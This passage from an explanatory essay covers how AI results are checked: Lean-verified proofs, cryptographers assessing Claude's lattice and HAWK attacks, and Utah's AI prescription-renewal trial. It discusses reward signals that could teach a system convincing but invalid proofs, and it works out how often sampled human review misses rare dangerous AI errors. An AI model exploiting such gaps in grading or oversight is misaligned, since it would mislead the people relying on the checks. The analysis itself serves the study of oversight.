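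The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture has a certificate from Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Lean tests whether each step follows from earlier steps by fixed rules of logic, regardless of who wrote the proof or how persuasive it sounds. A reader still has to check that the formal statement being proved matches the question people care about, but this is far easier than checking the whole proof. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that human experts have also gone through the proof and understood it.

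If Lean accepts only valid proofs, even a million attempts at proving a false theorem will fail, whereas a human reviewer may approve bad work after fifty attempts. A developer can therefore train a system on whether Lean accepts its proofs without teaching it to write convincing but invalid ones, as long as the statements to be proved are the right ones.

Some questions remain even after a proof passes. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on *lattice cryptography*, with results that an internal Claude model had found. Lattice cryptography builds codes from hard problems about regular grids of points and should resist quantum computers. One paper presents an attack, and three support the security of some lattice systems. Lean checked these proofs as well, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026).

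The attack solves certain lattice problems in *quasi-polynomial* time on a quantum computer, meaning that the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size n, but far more slowly than an exponential. For example, when n is 1,024, n^(log₂ n) is 2^100, whereas 2^n is 2^1024. Banks and governments needed to know whether the attack made the codes they were adopting unsafe, which they could not learn from a proof of the theorem.

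The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the main American standards for lattice cryptography. The panel also expected the attack to improve, and advised organisations to continue moving to codes designed to resist quantum computers.

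The panel's work is a good example of human experts assessing a result they had not found themselves. The panel could compare the problems the attack solves with the standards, which people had designed and studied for years. The panel's forecast is less certain because it depends on what people or AI systems will discover next. If an AI system had designed the standards too, the panel would have had much less evidence to base its assessment on.

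Human peers can miss serious weaknesses, as they did with HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes how the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. If a key was supposed to take 2^128 steps to break, the attack would take 2^64, about 18 billion billion times fewer. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

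We can't estimate how often expert review fails from one broken scheme, especially since people hear more about the schemes that break. Nobody had deployed HAWK yet, so the flaw surfaced while review was still meant to be finding flaws. But two years of review without finding a flaw was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, even though the reviewers were trying hard to break the scheme.

The quick withdrawal also shows that the flaw was far easier to confirm than to find. Cryptographers had failed to find the attack in two years, but the designers accepted within a day that it was serious.

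### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Most work has no equivalent of Lean, and medicine is far from having one. Utah has nevertheless begun to let an AI system make a small medical decision. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy approved a trial in which software from Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the trial covers 192 drugs.

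The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* gives the company relief from some of the usual rules, but the software does not hold a medical licence like a doctor's. Such agreements last one to three years, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. A regulator can presumably end one more easily than a licensing board can revoke a doctor's licence, and the company has to show results to continue.

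Doctronic also has malpractice insurance that covers the AI, which the company says holds the system to the same legal standard as a doctor (Fortune, 2026). But the insurance doesn't settle who is liable. Michelle Mello, the malpractice researcher, says in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not decided whether the company takes on the responsibility of the doctor who would normally sign the prescription, mostly because the question hasn't come before them.

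The trial's main measure of the AI is whether doctors agree with it. A doctor reviews the first 250 prescription renewals in each category of medicine before the AI can handle that category alone, and Doctronic then samples 10% at random. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The company had earlier claimed that its system matched doctors' decisions 99.2% of the time, though the two figures may measure different things.

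Those doctors worked for Doctronic, which is a weakness, and the state has started an independent review. Judging the AI by its agreement with doctors also resembles the custom rule in malpractice law, because both treat whatever doctors do as correct. That is reasonable for renewing a blood-pressure prescription, but if the AI became better than the doctors, the reviewers would mark it down for some of its best decisions.

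The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) makes a similar comparison with ordinary practice when it considers whether the AI should need access to a patient's existing medical records. It weighs the advantages of access against how much information American prescribers routinely have. If doctors often renew prescriptions without the full record, an AI that does the same may be no worse than they are, though the missing information could still matter.

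The checks are better at measuring ordinary disagreement than at finding rare, dangerous mistakes. A system that makes a dangerous mistake in 1% of renewals has about an 8% chance of handling 250 without making one (0.99^250). If it later makes 10 dangerous mistakes in 10,000 renewals, a random 10% sample will miss all of them about 35% of the time (0.9^10), even if the reviewer would recognise every one.

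Utah has also limited the harm the system can do. The trial excludes injectable drugs and drugs for pain and attention deficit disorder, and an official with no medical training can check whether the AI has renewed one of those. Mello considers most of the drugs the trial covers low-risk, but she warns that such projects tend to expand quickly, and Utah has already approved a second company. If the state moves on to decisions that doctors often get wrong, their agreement with the AI will be a poorer measure of whether it is safe.
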